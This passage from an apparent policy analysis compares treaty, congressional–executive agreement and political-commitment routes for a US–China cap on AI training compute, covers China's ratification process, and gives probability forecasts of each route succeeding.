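This route needs the fewest votes of any that would produce an enforceable and internationally binding cap. Its weakness is that the only close precedent, SALT I, imposed nothing on private industry. AI companies would lobby over every definition, and several congressional committees would claim a role.

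#### As a political commitment

The two governments could announce the same limits on the day they finished writing them, without a vote in Congress.

The President could then ask companies to observe the cap voluntarily. Most would have a commercial reason to agree only if their competitors did. The administration could pressure those that refused, perhaps by threatening another export order like the one in June, but using a power over exports to control domestic training would invite a lawsuit. Chinese inspectors could enter only with the owners' permission.

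A political commitment would avoid the treaty vote. But if the President wanted the cap to bind companies, Congress would still have to pass the same domestic law as under the other two routes, and that would be the main vote on the cap.

| Route | Votes needed for an enforceable US cap | Binding between the governments? | Historical guide to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 67 in the Senate, then a law | Yes | Median of 1,223 days for two-party treaties, plus any wait for the law |
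| Congressional–executive agreement | One law, with 60 votes to end debate | Yes | SALT I took 130 days from signature to entry into force |
| Political commitment | One law, with 60 votes to end debate | No | Days for the promise; no good guide for the law |

Changing the cap later would raise the same questions. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing, so a fixed cap would become less effective. A treaty that relied on amendments to change the cap could need another two-thirds Senate vote each time, as START II did. Letting the joint commission lower the cap would be quicker, but senators might object to giving that power to officials who had to negotiate with China.

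### How China approves agreements

China has no equivalent of the two-thirds vote. Under its constitution and a 1990 law on treaties, a major agreement goes through these steps:

1. The State Council, China's cabinet, oversees the negotiations and examines the signed text.
2. It submits the treaty to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The committee has about 170 members and usually meets every two months.
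3. The committee decides whether China should ratify the treaty, by a simple majority of all its members.
4. China's President ratifies the treaty in line with that decision, and the Foreign Ministry exchanges or deposits the instrument.

The Standing Committee must approve political treaties, agreements that conflict with existing Chinese laws, and any agreement whose parties have decided to require ratification. The State Council can approve many others. A binding compute cap would probably need the committee's approval, but an incident channel would not.

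The Communist Party's leaders settle important questions before the committee votes, so the committee is very unlikely to openly reject an agreement that Xi had signed. The leaders can still delay ratification. China and the United States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on the same day in September 1996, and neither country has ratified it.

China's ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that Beijing may also time its approval of a treaty to Washington's. China signed the convention in January 1993, and the National People's Congress Standing Committee approved it in December 1996. China deposited its instrument of ratification on 25 April 1997, the day after the US Senate's vote and the same day as the United States. China could also wait for the Senate to vote on an AI treaty before completing its own approval, so that it would not be bound by stricter rules at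 home while American companies remained free of them.

### An illustrative forecast

The forecast starts from the nine treaties that the United States made with Moscow alone. Within two years of signature, the Senate had consented to five of them and four were in force. Within five years, five were in force.

A compute cap would need domestic legislation. In Kelley and Pevehouse's study of treaties with three or more parties, the need for legislation lengthened the time the Senate took by about 55 per cent. If the same delay applied to the nine treaties, the median wait between signing and entry into force would rise from 1,223 days to 1,394, or almost four years. The number in force within one year of signing would fall from three to two.

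The next table gives the estimated chance that each route would lead to an agreement in operation, with a cap enforceable in the United States, within two years of signature. The estimates assume that both Presidents sign the same text in early 2027 and want it to succeed. The estimate for each later step also assumes that the earlier steps have been completed.

| Step | Treaty | Congressional–executive agreement | Political commitment and a US law |
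|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the Senate consents | 45% | Not needed | Not needed |
| Congress passes the law | 60% | 50% | 35% |
| China completes its approval | 80% | 80% | Not needed |
| Overall chance | 22% | 40% | 35% |

For the treaty, the calculation is 0.45 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.22. The assumptions behind the figures are:

- **Senate consent.** The historical rate is five out of nine, or 56 per cent. The estimate is lower because recent votes have been closer and foreign inspections of private companies would be controversial.
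- **The US law.** Senators who had just approved a treaty would usually support a law to carry it out, but the two earlier inspection laws took 18 and 33 months after the Senate's consent. The figure for the congressional–executive agreement is a judgement, since SALT I is a single case. It is lower for a political commitment because members would be restricting American companies in return for a promise that did not bind China.
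- **China's approval.** Beijing can act within months, but it has left the test ban treaty unratified for thirty years.

The ranking depends on these judgements. If Congress prepared the law while the Senate considered the treaty, the chance of passing the law in time might rise to 90 per cent and the treaty's overall chance to 32 per cent. If many senators refused on principle to approve arms limits by ordinary law, the chance of passing the congressional–executive agreement might fall from 50 to 30 per cent, which would put its overall chance at 24 per cent, barely above the treaty's.

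Two years is also close to the political limit. The Congress that meets in January 2027 ends in January 2029, and Trump leaves office the same month. Supporters of an unfinished treaty or bill would then have to start again with a new Congress and a President who might not want it.

The chance of such a cap at all is much lower than these figures because neither government has proposed one. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for safety cooperation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

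### How formal should a deal be?

On 23 September 2026, the day Xi's visit began, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues wrote to Trump about AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* says they asked for a "formal agreement". They wanted the talks to cover testing, monitoring, human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification" of whatever the two governments agreed.

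A formal agreement could take any of the three routes, but serious verification would require more than the September texts provide. The seventeen senators who signed the letter are only about a quarter of the 67 needed for a treaty. The letter shows that some senators want limits, but it doesn't show that they would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

The strongest case for a binding treaty is that if a more powerful model could give one country a lasting military or economic advantage, each government would have a reason to break an informal cap secretly and to suspect the other of doing the same. Draft treaties therefore combine strict limits with inspections and controls on chips. A low cap probably would not survive without verification. But a treaty strict enough to remove the temptation to cheat would also be the hardest to get through the Senate, and it would not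 bind either country during the years before it entered into force.

Other analysts prefer parallel national measures. Each government would adopt its own testing rules, incident reports or training limits and keep them as long as the other did the same. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew short-range nuclear weapons this way in 1991. Governments could start at once and adjust their rules as the technology changed, without returning to the Senate. The approach suits testing and incident reporting, which benefit each country even if the other stops, better than training limits, because a country that kept to its limit while the other cheated would fall behind.

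National measures also have gaps that an agreement might not fix. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Neither government could recall a dangerous model that the other had allowed its companies to release.

Some people argue that China would find an American promise credible only if the Senate consented to it. China took part in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and saw the United States leave it. Nyarko found that treaties last longer than executive agreements, which gives this argument some support.

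Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. If an agreement capped private companies, the domestic law imposing the cap might reassure Beijing more than a Senate vote on the treaty would. A President who withdrew from the agreement could not repeal that law alone, and American companies would have to obey the cap until Congress changed the law. The law would be less reassuring if the administration stopped enforcing it, or if Congress had written it to expire when the agreement ended.
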